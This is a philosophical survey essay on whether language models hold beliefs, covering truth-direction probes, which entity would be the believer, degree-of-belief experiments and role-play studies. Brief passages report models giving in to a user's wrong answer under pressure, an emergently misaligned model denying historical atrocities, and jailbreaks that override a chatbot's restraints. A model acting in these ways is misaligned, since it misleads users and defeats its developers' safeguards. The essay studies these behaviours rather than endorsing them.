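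New names are harder to explain with the library comparison. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, it cannot have inherited this reference from the training text. In a more difficult case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and describes it using names it gives to the parts, which did not exist until the model printed them.

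Philosophers commonly hold that introducing a name takes an intention to refer to something. A defender of the library comparison could look for this intention in the people around the model, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each proposed source. The intention probably doesn't come from the people who rate outputs during RLHF, because models without RLHF seem able to introduce names too. It doesn't have to come from the user either, because a program that generates random prompts could produce the one the user typed. If a reader's interpretation were enough, a frog whose croak reliably preceded rain and happened to sound like "rain" would be speaking English. The problem disappears if the model itself has beliefs and intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald count its ability to introduce new names as some evidence that it does. They acknowledge that someone could instead deny that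 the new names refer to anything.

The picture example is stronger than the Robespierre example. A reader can identify Robespierre from the biographical details, all of which the model could have taken from existing text, and the invented name adds little. With the picture, the model has to keep using each name for the same part, which is harder to explain as transmission. But interpretationists already rely on this sort of consistent behaviour, so the example offers little more to someone who rejects their account of belief.

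### Does output need an intention to mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that these outputs have even the meaning a photocopied text has. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They conclude that her intention determines what she said, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the baseball bat.

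Such intentions need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains her choice of word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model could play this role, and that readers give its output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They compare this to reading a sentence in the trail an ant leaves in the sand.

Their case for requiring intentions is stronger than their case that models lack them. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the initial vector, but the layers then revise it according to the surrounding words, as they do for "bank". They also say that a model remembers only how often tokens occur together and has no memories about places. This may be so, but inferring it from the training objective would repeat the redescription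 fallacy.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But if the same texts had different meanings, most of their true statements would become false, unless the world were different too. The example is better evidence that text alone does not determine what it is about. It therefore supports requiring some connection between the model and the world, which is a separate question from whether the model has intentions.

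Meaningless output would also not prove that a model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French aloud phonetically without knowing the language has plenty of beliefs, whether or not the sounds mean anything when that person makes them. Whether a model has beliefs depends on the part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about its inner states, which researchers can examine directly.

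### Belief as an inner state

Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if it has an inner state that represents what is believed and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions on representation from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to a selection process such as evolution or training.

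Their main example is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. A probe predicted from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To test whether the network itself used this information, the researchers altered the activations that stood for particular squares, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study of Meta's language model Llama 2, in which probes recovered the positions of places on a world map. So a network trained only on text can have inner states that track geography, which Shanahan had doubted.

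Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, because beliefs must also guide behaviour in a reasonably stable way. They think representationalists can settle this question more easily than interpretationists can. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, but they have less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

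### How to find a truth direction

To believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, a network would need both a representation of where the two countries are and the inner tag for truth that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. Researchers have looked for such a tag by comparing a network's activations on true and false statements. Each statement produces thousands of numbers at a given layer, which the researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. They subtract the average of the points for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives an arrow from falsehood towards truth called the truth direction. To classify a new statement, they project its point onto the arrow to measure how far along it the point lies.

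Suppose each statement produced only two numbers, x and y. In the invented figures below, we find the direction from the first four statements. The true ones average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3), so the arrow from the false average to the true one is (3, −1), and a statement's score is 3x − y. (A proper projection also divides by the arrow's length, which rescales every score equally.) True statements average a score of 10 and false ones 0, so 5 is a natural dividing line.

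| Statement | Activations (x, y) | Score | Verdict of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 8 | used to find the direction |
| Cairo is in Egypt | (5, 3) | 12 | used to find the direction |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 2) | 1 | used to find the direction |
| Cairo is in Brazil | (1, 4) | −1 | used to find the direction |
| Lima is in Peru | (4, 1) | 11 | true (correct) |
| Lima is in Norway | (2, 4) | 2 | false (correct) |
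| Lima is not in Peru | (4, 2) | 10 | true (wrong) |
| Lima is not in Norway | (1, 3) | 0 | false (wrong) |

The last two rows show a common failure. This direction separates the training statements perfectly, but it seems to track whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without the word "not".

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this method, called mass-mean probing, and concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of statements along such a direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found preliminary evidence that only more capable models have consistent truth directions.

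*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one way that training a network to predict words can produce a truth direction, using a very small network with a single layer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so a network that could tell which kind of text it was reading would predict the rest more accurately. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned over a longer period to separate true from false. The paper also reports signs of the same pattern in full-sized language models. Sensitivity to truth can therefore develop without any access to the world outside the text, at least where the text is mostly right.

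### Would a truth direction be a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an inner state can usefully play the role of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state should usually match the facts on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Probes do well here, at least on simple statements, but their success can be misleading because settled facts share many properties besides truth, such as being easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein found this when they re-examined probes that two other researchers had trained on statements without negations. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they included sentences with "not".

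Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and should stay the same when a claim is reworded. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent believer should not hold that the number is both even and odd.

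Recent evidence on negation is more encouraging. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scores probes from different layers of a network by the chance that each ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. Probes for simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, like the invented example above. The problem went away in the middle layers. The network seems to process "not" later than it recognises which things belong together, so at least some of the earlier failures may have come from probing the wrong layer. Coherence across longer chains of reasoning is a harder test.

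Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work on every subject. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They used five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and claims about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

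This breadth makes it less clear that the direction marks beliefs about the world. One of the fictional statements was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which a reader can accept as correct without believing that the ring existed. If a direction scores this statement the same way as one about the boiling point of water, it may be measuring whether a statement is correct according to the relevant source. Ying and colleagues also found narrower directions that worked on only one type of statement, which suggests that the model does not treat fact and fiction entirely alike.

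The probes failed when users put pressure on the model. The researchers asked it science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a fictitious user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. Probes trained on the five types of statement could hardly distinguish cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own, scoring about 0.55. They did somewhat better on base models.

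In another test, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore have scored close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model did as expected should have scored close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, it performed well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside the narrower ones, and that training on one type of statement often fails to find it.

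Use requires the model to draw on the state in producing its output. Researchers test this by changing the activations. In the invented example, adding the arrow (3, −1) to the point for "Lima is in Norway" moves it to (5, 3) and raises its score from 2 to 12. If the model uses this direction, it should now respond to the statement more as it does to true ones. Bao and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark found their directions highly causal in such experiments.

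Ying and colleagues found much weaker effects in a smaller Llama model. They gave it 1,024 factual questions and measured how likely it rated the correct answer compared with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. If it had rated the correct answer three times as likely as the wrong one, an average push along the narrow directions would have raised this to about 3.15 times, while a push along the general direction would have lowered it to about 2.8. The effects were minimal where the model had initially rated the wrong answer as more likely, so the narrow directions mostly strengthened an existing tendency towards the correct answer. The results are hard to compare with Marks and Tegmark's because the two studies used different models and questions.

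None of these directions clearly meets all four standards. The general direction comes closest to uniformity but did not help the model answer correctly, while the narrow directions that did help are not uniform. Millière and Buckner also report in their survey that current methods fall short of the standards. Failing uniformity counts less against belief than failing the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because they want beliefs that researchers can measure, and a model could in principle store its beliefs about numbers differently from its beliefs about cities. But a state that makes no difference to what a system says or does is hard to regard as a belief on any of these accounts.

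Beliefs must also be able to be false. Millière and Buckner describe a test for inner misrepresentation that could be adapted to the Burundi question. If a model answers that Tanzania is south of Rwanda, researchers could check whether its inner state marks that statement as true, and whether correcting the state also corrects the answer. If both held, the model would have acted on something very like a false belief. If the state marked the statement as false, the error must have arisen elsewhere, perhaps in the random draw of the next token.

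### Five requirements for belief

The philosophers discussed here disagree about what belief is, but between them they look for five things. Some are required for having beliefs at all, while others only strengthen the case that a model has them.

| Requirement | What it asks of a system | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to evidence | It changes its view when the evidence counts against it | Shanahan, and Grace Helton, whose argument follows below |
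| Consistency | Its answers fit together across wordings and subjects | Interpretationists; Herrmann and Levinstein |
| Guidance of action | What it supposedly believes affects what it does | Dispositionalists and interpretationists above all, but also representationalists |
| Connection to the world | Its states depend in some way on the things they are about | Shanahan; representationalists; Hattiangadi and Schoubye |
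| Persistence | Its beliefs last beyond the moment in which it uses them | Dispositionalists; Goldstein and Levinstein, in discussing stability |

A text-only model running in a loop is somewhat consistent, and its inner states affect at least what it writes. It is connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Externalists about reference such as Cappelen and Dever consider this connection sufficient, but Shanahan does not. Persistence and response to evidence are harder to assess because a model stores information in two places.

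The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody has a belief they cannot change. Her reasons are that a believer ought to give up a belief given strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it might seem to have no beliefs by this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that new text in the context window still changes the model's answers. They accept that this may give it only occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, and not the dispositional beliefs that people keep while thinking about something else.

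The weights persist from one conversation to the next but do not change in response to what a user says. The activations do change, but they last only as long as the conversation. Human beliefs both respond to new information and persist. Someone who reads in the morning that a bridge has closed can go all day without thinking about it and still take another road home.

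## Which entity would hold the beliefs?

To judge whether a believer is consistent, or whether it responds to evidence, we must first decide which answers belong to it. Suppose Ann tells a chatbot that the bridge into town has closed, and it plans a route for her along another road. At the same moment Ben, who has not heard about the closure, asks the same chatbot for directions, and it sends him over the bridge. If one believer gave both answers, it contradicted itself, but if there were two believers, one had received news that the other had not.

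Shanahan's proposal that the whole system is the better candidate leaves open which entity would hold the beliefs, because a chatbot product does not divide neatly into separate systems. The same model serves many conversations at once, and each conversation can run on many machines. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a server in New York handling one step, a server in Texas the next and one in California the third. A product may also switch models during a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that some versions of GPT-5 route individual messages to different internal models. Users see none of this in the chat window, which looks like an ordinary messaging app. The research organisation Rethink Priorities argues that this familiarity encourages people to think of chatbots much as they think of human conversation partners.

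Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and the number of believers in the following case depends on which one we choose. Suppose Ann sends three messages to a chat product. Model A answers the first on a machine in New York and the second on a machine in Texas. The product then switches to model B, which answers the third on a machine in California. Ben sends one message, which model A answers on the same Texas machine.

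| Candidate | What it is | Possible believers in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | Two: A and B |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running a model | Three: one in each state, with Texas serving both users |
| Virtual instance | A model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Three: A with Ann, B with Ann, A with Ben |
| Thread | A chain of instances that hand on one conversation | Two: Ann's and Ben's |
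| Persona | A recognisable character that a model produces | Depends on whether the character changes, and on whether the same character in two conversations counts once or twice |

### Quasi-beliefs and five desiderata

The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. He calls a typical entity of this kind "Aura". His correspondents often say that Aura has its own beliefs and projects, and many are convinced that it is conscious. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what these people and other chatbot users are talking to.

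Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to avoid having to settle first whether chatbots have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that the bridge has closed if an observer could suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists would say that such a system has the belief, while Chalmers leaves that open. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment.

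Congdon objects that the term therefore fails to capture what distinguishes a modern chatbot from ELIZA, which could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. This is a fair criticism of how much the term explains, but it matters less for the question of which entity holds the beliefs. People who attribute real beliefs to chatbots also have to answer that question, as do people who think such talk is only a useful fiction.

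Chalmers looks for an entity that meets five desiderata, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. The entity should actually process the user's messages and produce the replies (interactivity). It should last through the conversation (persistence), and its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together (coherence). The quasi-beliefs a theory attributes to it should be the ones it appears to have (faithfulness). It should also be a single system (unity).

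It is reasonable to require that the entity a user is talking to persist. Persistence is less obviously necessary for belief, since a conversation could in principle involve several believers, one after another. Someone interested mainly in belief might therefore weigh the five differently from Chalmers.

### The model and the hardware

The case for ascribing the beliefs to the model is that whatever it has learned about African geography is in its weights, which Ann's and Ben's conversations both use. If the model has a belief about Burundi, it seems excessive to say that it forms a million separate beliefs when a million people open a chat window.

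Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of the beliefs for three reasons. It is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, whereas a conversation partner does. It also behaves so differently across conversations that no single character fits it.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman develop the third point in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As interpretationists, they look for entities whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing to them a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They conclude that the model as a whole is not such an entity. The same weights may produce arguments for a tax in one conversation and against it in another because the users asked for different things, so attributing a single set of beliefs and desires to the model would predict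 both conversations badly. They find that individual instances fit better, and describe them as wanting to be helpful, honest and harmless, and as taking on further goals from the prompt.

These objections are stronger against some beliefs than others. The first does not apply if the candidate is the model as it runs. The second rules out the model as the holder of Ann's news about the bridge, but a belief about Burundi need not change during a conversation. The variation that Goldstein and Lederman describe mostly concerns goals and opinions. A model that argues both for and against a tax may still give the same answer about Burundi every time.

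A physical instance is at least a concrete thing that does the computing. However, Ann's conversation moves between machines, so treating the instance as the believer splits the conversation among several believers, none of which lasts through all of it. The view also combines unrelated conversations, since the Texas machine answers Ben while serving Ann. That machine would have to believe that the bridge is closed and also recommend crossing it.

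*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, recounts Chalmers's comparison with online shopping, which suggests that the hardware is not the entity that would hold the beliefs. Software on machines around the world implements a shopping cart on Amazon's website, yet a customer has one cart and can see what is in it. A virtual entity of this kind is real, although no particular machine is the cart. The example shows that something can persist while its hardware changes. It leaves open whether such a thing can also have beliefs, since nobody thinks that a shopping cart does.

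### Is the lasting conversation partner an illusion?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a dialogue system persists in the way users suppose. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he describes a conversation as a series of separate processing events, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas. Many large models also send each piece of input through only some of their many sub-networks. Birch thinks that only a written record of the conversation continues from one step to the next. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient from a colleague. The second doctor receives the first doctor's notes, but nobody would say that the first doctor's mind continues in the second. Birch therefore calls the lasting character a "persisting interlocutor illusion", though he allows that a single run of the network might have momentary mental states.

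Two instances of one model resemble each other much more closely than two doctors do. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that if the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, the first doctor's psychology would plausibly continue. Two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates of this sort.

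Beckmann and Butlin argue that much more than text connects the steps. For each token, a component called an attention head calculates a key, which indicates what kind of information is present, and a value, which contains the information. The software stores both. At a later token, the head calculates a query, compares it with all the stored keys and takes in each value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Beckmann and Butlin count 8 heads in each. At token 101, which has 100 tokens before it, this gives 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers, for a single prediction.

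The count alone does not establish a psychological connection, since a weather simulation also passes enormous quantities of numbers from one step to the next. What the links carry matters more, and there is some evidence about that. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming one. Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of the new line, and attention carried it forward as Claude wrote the rest. Beckmann and Butlin compare this feature to an intention, because it came before the action, guided it and brought about the result it represented.

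They also ran a small experiment with an Aura-like conversation, in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged but moved the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies about 15 per cent towards the activity typical of a helpful assistant. When asked "who are you?", the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, but after the change it called itself a language model in all ten. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the stored states. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it counts directly against the claim that only the text connects one step with another.

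Birch's argument is stronger when a conversation moves between machines. Companies usually find it too expensive to send the stored keys and values, so they send only the text, and the new machine rebuilds the keys and values by running the model over the transcript again. But the same model running over the same text produces almost exactly the same states, including ones like the plan to write "rabbit". A second copy of the model can therefore recover far more from the transcript than a second doctor can from medical notes. Beckmann and Butlin accept that one could describe this either as a single virtual instance with interruptions or as a series of instances, each of which reconstructs the history of the one before.

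The sub-networks are a smaller difficulty than Birch suggests. In the design that Beckmann and Butlin describe, the attention components are the same for every token, and only one other part of each layer varies with the token's route. Such a model is therefore less like a set of separate models than Birch's description implies.

### What happens when the model changes?

Chalmers prefers threads to virtual instances because a product can switch models without the user noticing a change in who they are talking to. He defines a thread as a chain of instances in which each succeeds the one before, counting each instance only for the time it spends on one step of the conversation. One instance succeeds another if the software sends it the other's conversation, including the latest exchange, as context. The instances that handled Ann's three messages form one thread, although they involved three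 machines and two models.

This resembles the view that a person's identity over time depends on psychological continuity rather than on having the same body. Chalmers illustrates the choice with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. Each employee is one person if identity depends on the body, but may be two if it depends on memory. Chalmers leans toward the psychological view for both people and AI systems.

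Beckmann and Butlin use the same idea to argue against threads. Only the model that calculated the keys and values can use them, so a new model has to build its own from the transcript. If the product switches models just after Claude has written "His hunger", the new model receives those two words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and it might continue "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin think that suddenly replacing all the inner states looks more like one mind succeeding another than like one mind carrying on.

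How much is lost when model B replaces model A depends on whether the transcript records the state. Ann's statement that the bridge has closed is in the transcript, so model B will probably plan around the closure just as model A did. A plan or suspicion that model A never put into words may be lost. Ascribing a stated belief to the thread or to the virtual instance will therefore often yield the same predictions. The disagreement matters most to representationalists, who identify a belief with an inner state and so have more reason to say that the believer ends at the switch.

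Congdon imagines software that alternates between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token. Congdon has not tried this but expects the text would still make sense, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. It is easier to defend the conclusion that coherent text is poor evidence for a single believer. Two people can write a sensible letter by alternating words, and the letter may express a belief that only one of them has.

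### Could the character be the believer?

A virtual instance can itself be inconsistent. If a user persuades a chatbot to play a villain, its apparent values may reverse within one reply, and Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are of limited use if a single prompt can invert them. One response is to attribute the quasi-beliefs to the persona. The helpful assistant then has one set and the villain another, and neither is incoherent.

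Beckmann and Butlin cite research suggesting that a model's many fleeting characters are more orderly than they seemed until recently. Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, including an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaged each model's activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles in Google's Gemma 2, while Llama 3.3 required 19. The main direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as demon and sage. In a conversation that gradually encouraged a model to talk about its own experience, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end. When the researchers limited this movement, the Aura-like talk disappeared.

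Beckmann and Butlin derive two candidates from this work. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active, so Ann's conversation would gain a new mind if the assistant turned into Aura. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that operate whenever a certain persona is active, so every conversation with the same assistant involves the same mind. They do not choose between these two views and the ordinary virtual instance.

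They acknowledge a problem with the instance-persona view. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people generally regard him as one man who changed, and he kept his memories. Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant took in earlier in the conversation. If Ann had mentioned the bridge to the assistant, Aura would know about it at once, which is odd if Aura has only just come into existence.

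Keeling and Street argue that a character emerges from the conversation, in which user and model each form expectations about the other, rather than being located in the model or in the user's imagination. Their argument depends on interpretationism, particularly Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. On this view, mental states are real if attributing them provides such a shortcut for predicting behaviour.

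*Bare Language Models, Embedded Dialogue Systems and the Ascription of Belief* first considers a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her dislike of bards, which he could never do by studying Roberta's neurons. But he can predict it just as well from what Roberta believes about the Queen and her wish to keep the game going. The paper concludes that the Queen has no mind of her own, because this second explanation requires two minds instead of four and still works when a player steps out of character to argue about the rules.

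A chatbot differs from the Queen only if nothing behind it does what Roberta does for the Queen. Keeling and Street argue that the model cannot do this, because several models or copies may contribute to one character, and because a model outside its assistant role shows little sign of a unified psychology. They also reject the suggestion that the character comes entirely from the user. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to make the same predictions about Wilson, since the ball does nothing that could correct them. A chatbot's replies can show that a user's prediction was wrong, and two users who made the same wrong prediction would have the same reason to revise it.

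On this account, a character can survive a change of model if the new model can continue it, much as successive men play the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. A character can also survive a gradual drift in personality, but a sudden jailbreak, in which a prompt overrides the chatbot's usual restraints, may replace it with another. Keeling and Street do not count every role, because an instruction to talk like a pirate, for example, may produce a character so thin that next-token prediction explains it equally well.

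The comparison with Wilson shows that users are not simply talking to themselves. The comparison with Roberta is harder to dismiss. Even if the model as a whole has no unified psychology, a virtual instance might have beliefs that differ from those of the character it produces, and researchers can look for them.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In a September 2026 study, Smolin and Wilder offer a way to compare some of the candidates by experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases in the first domain were profiles of patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Those in the second were parts of games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. Those in the third were descriptions of social science experiments, where the unknown was whether one condition would produce a higher average result than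 the other.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One asked only for the decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Four stated a probability above which the model should say yes, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

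Smolin and Wilder matched these last three groups so that a consistent decision-maker would treat them alike. A bet might gain r points if the patient has the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). For a gain of nine points, the break-even probability is 10 per cent. A model that puts the risk at 15 per cent should take this bet. It should also recommend screening if told to screen at 10 per cent or above, or if told that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person.

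For every case, a statistical procedure inferred one number z between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief. The number was linked to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z), and a and b are fitted separately for each prompt. The procedure requires b to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose the tipping point for some prompt is 10 per cent and z is 0.2. If b is 3, the model says yes about 92 per cent of the time, and if b is 0.5 it does so only 60 per cent of the time. A large b describes a model that acts almost by a fixed rule, and the more capable models came closer to this.

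The researchers then inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions on new cases, and did the same in reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so random guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, while less capable ones scored much lower. Replacing z with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. Weaker models were also affected by how a question was framed, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

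These results give more support to the model as the holder of the beliefs than Goldstein and Lederman's argument might suggest. The prompts were separate queries, so the 16 answers about a patient came from 16 virtual instances that shared the weights and the patient's profile but no conversation. The answers nevertheless fitted a single degree of belief.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning makes instances diverge. Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without committing to a figure. They collected five such stretches of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then continued each one five times with a request for a probability. This produced 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers from each model in each domain. Typically, about half the variance in the answers to a case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Suppose, for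 example, that one stretch led to answers of 10 and 20 per cent and another to answers of 20 and 30 per cent. Half the variance would come from the difference between the two pairs' averages and half from the differences within each pair.

They also put all 16 prompts to instances that continued from the same reasoning. An answer usually predicted others from its own branch better than it predicted those from a different branch, sometimes by a wide margin, but predictions across branches still did better than chance. A model's instances therefore begin with similar degrees of belief and come to differ as they reason. At least for prediction, it makes sense to attribute what they share to the model and what they work out separately to the instance. All the cases were uncertain, and the branches would probably differ much less on a settled fact like the location of Burundi.

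None of this settles whether the degrees of belief are literally beliefs. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that they are. An interpretationist would count the results as direct evidence of belief, while a representationalist would want to find an inner state that corresponds to z and produces the answers. Shanahan could add that the models had no way to examine the patient. The tests also involved only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so they do not show whether a model would keep the same degree of belief over a long task.

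### Do models believe what they say in a role?

A chatbot playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined whether such a role changes only what a model says or also what it internally treats as true. They used 15 characters: ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. For each, they compiled 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics the character would have rejected. Darwin's first list included the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. All the statements are false by modern standards, so a difference in how the model treats the two lists should reflect the character's outlook rather than a general carelessness about truth.

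The researchers induced the characters in several ways, from a simple prompt to fine-tuning, and measured the results with truth probes. On the probes' scale, a model's average false statement scored 0 and its average true one scored 1. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a third test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

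For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, a condition in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. Its false claims came from other subjects, such as the denial of historical atrocities. These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
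|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a longer method that also trains the model on self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting made the model identify as the character every time, but neither prompting nor the first, lighter kind of fine-tuning changed its representation of truth much. When challenged, the model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as Darwin or another character. The small effect that remained was selective. After the lighter fine-tuning, the model defended 14 per cent of the false claims its character would have believed but only 0.5 per cent of those the character would have rejected. With Open Character Training, the figures were 62 and 13.5 per cent.

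A model in a shallow role therefore resembles Roberta. It produces the character's opinions while an inner state still separates modern truths from falsehoods, and that state has some influence on which claims it will defend. Claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average survived a challenge about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those one standard deviation below. So the simplest explanation of the aether claim is that the instance is playing someone who believes in the aether. Keeling and Street's own argument about the Queen would also count against attributing a separate mind to this Darwin.

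Deeper training weakens that explanation. After Open Character Training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the probes indicated that it had become less inclined to treat truths that people in the character's era rejected as true. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles from personas, which change a model's dispositions more thoroughly. They also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a truth direction varied with the persona, so the boundary may depend on the model and the method. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is. If so, the probes would show that the model still finds the aether implausible while playing Darwin, which is weaker evidence that it disbelieves in the aether.

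## Does reinforcement fine-tuning bring a model closer to belief?

The character training that led Llama to defend Darwin's opinions changed the model's weights, as all post-training does. Nearly every chatbot has gone through several rounds of post-training, so the model that answers a question about Burundi is no longer a pure predictor of text. How this affects belief depends on what the developers reward. They can reward the model for matching a text, for pleasing the people who rate its replies, or for reaching an answer that a program can check.

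### Three rewards for one question

Suppose a user writes, "The shop raised its price by 20 per cent and then cut it by 20 per cent, so it's back where it started, right?" The user is wrong, because a price of £100 rises to £120, and 20 per cent off £120 leaves £96.

Training on text does not take this into account. If half the pages containing this question continue with "Yes, the two changes cancel out", a model that predicts those pages perfectly will give that reply a probability of 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, except that developers choose the text.

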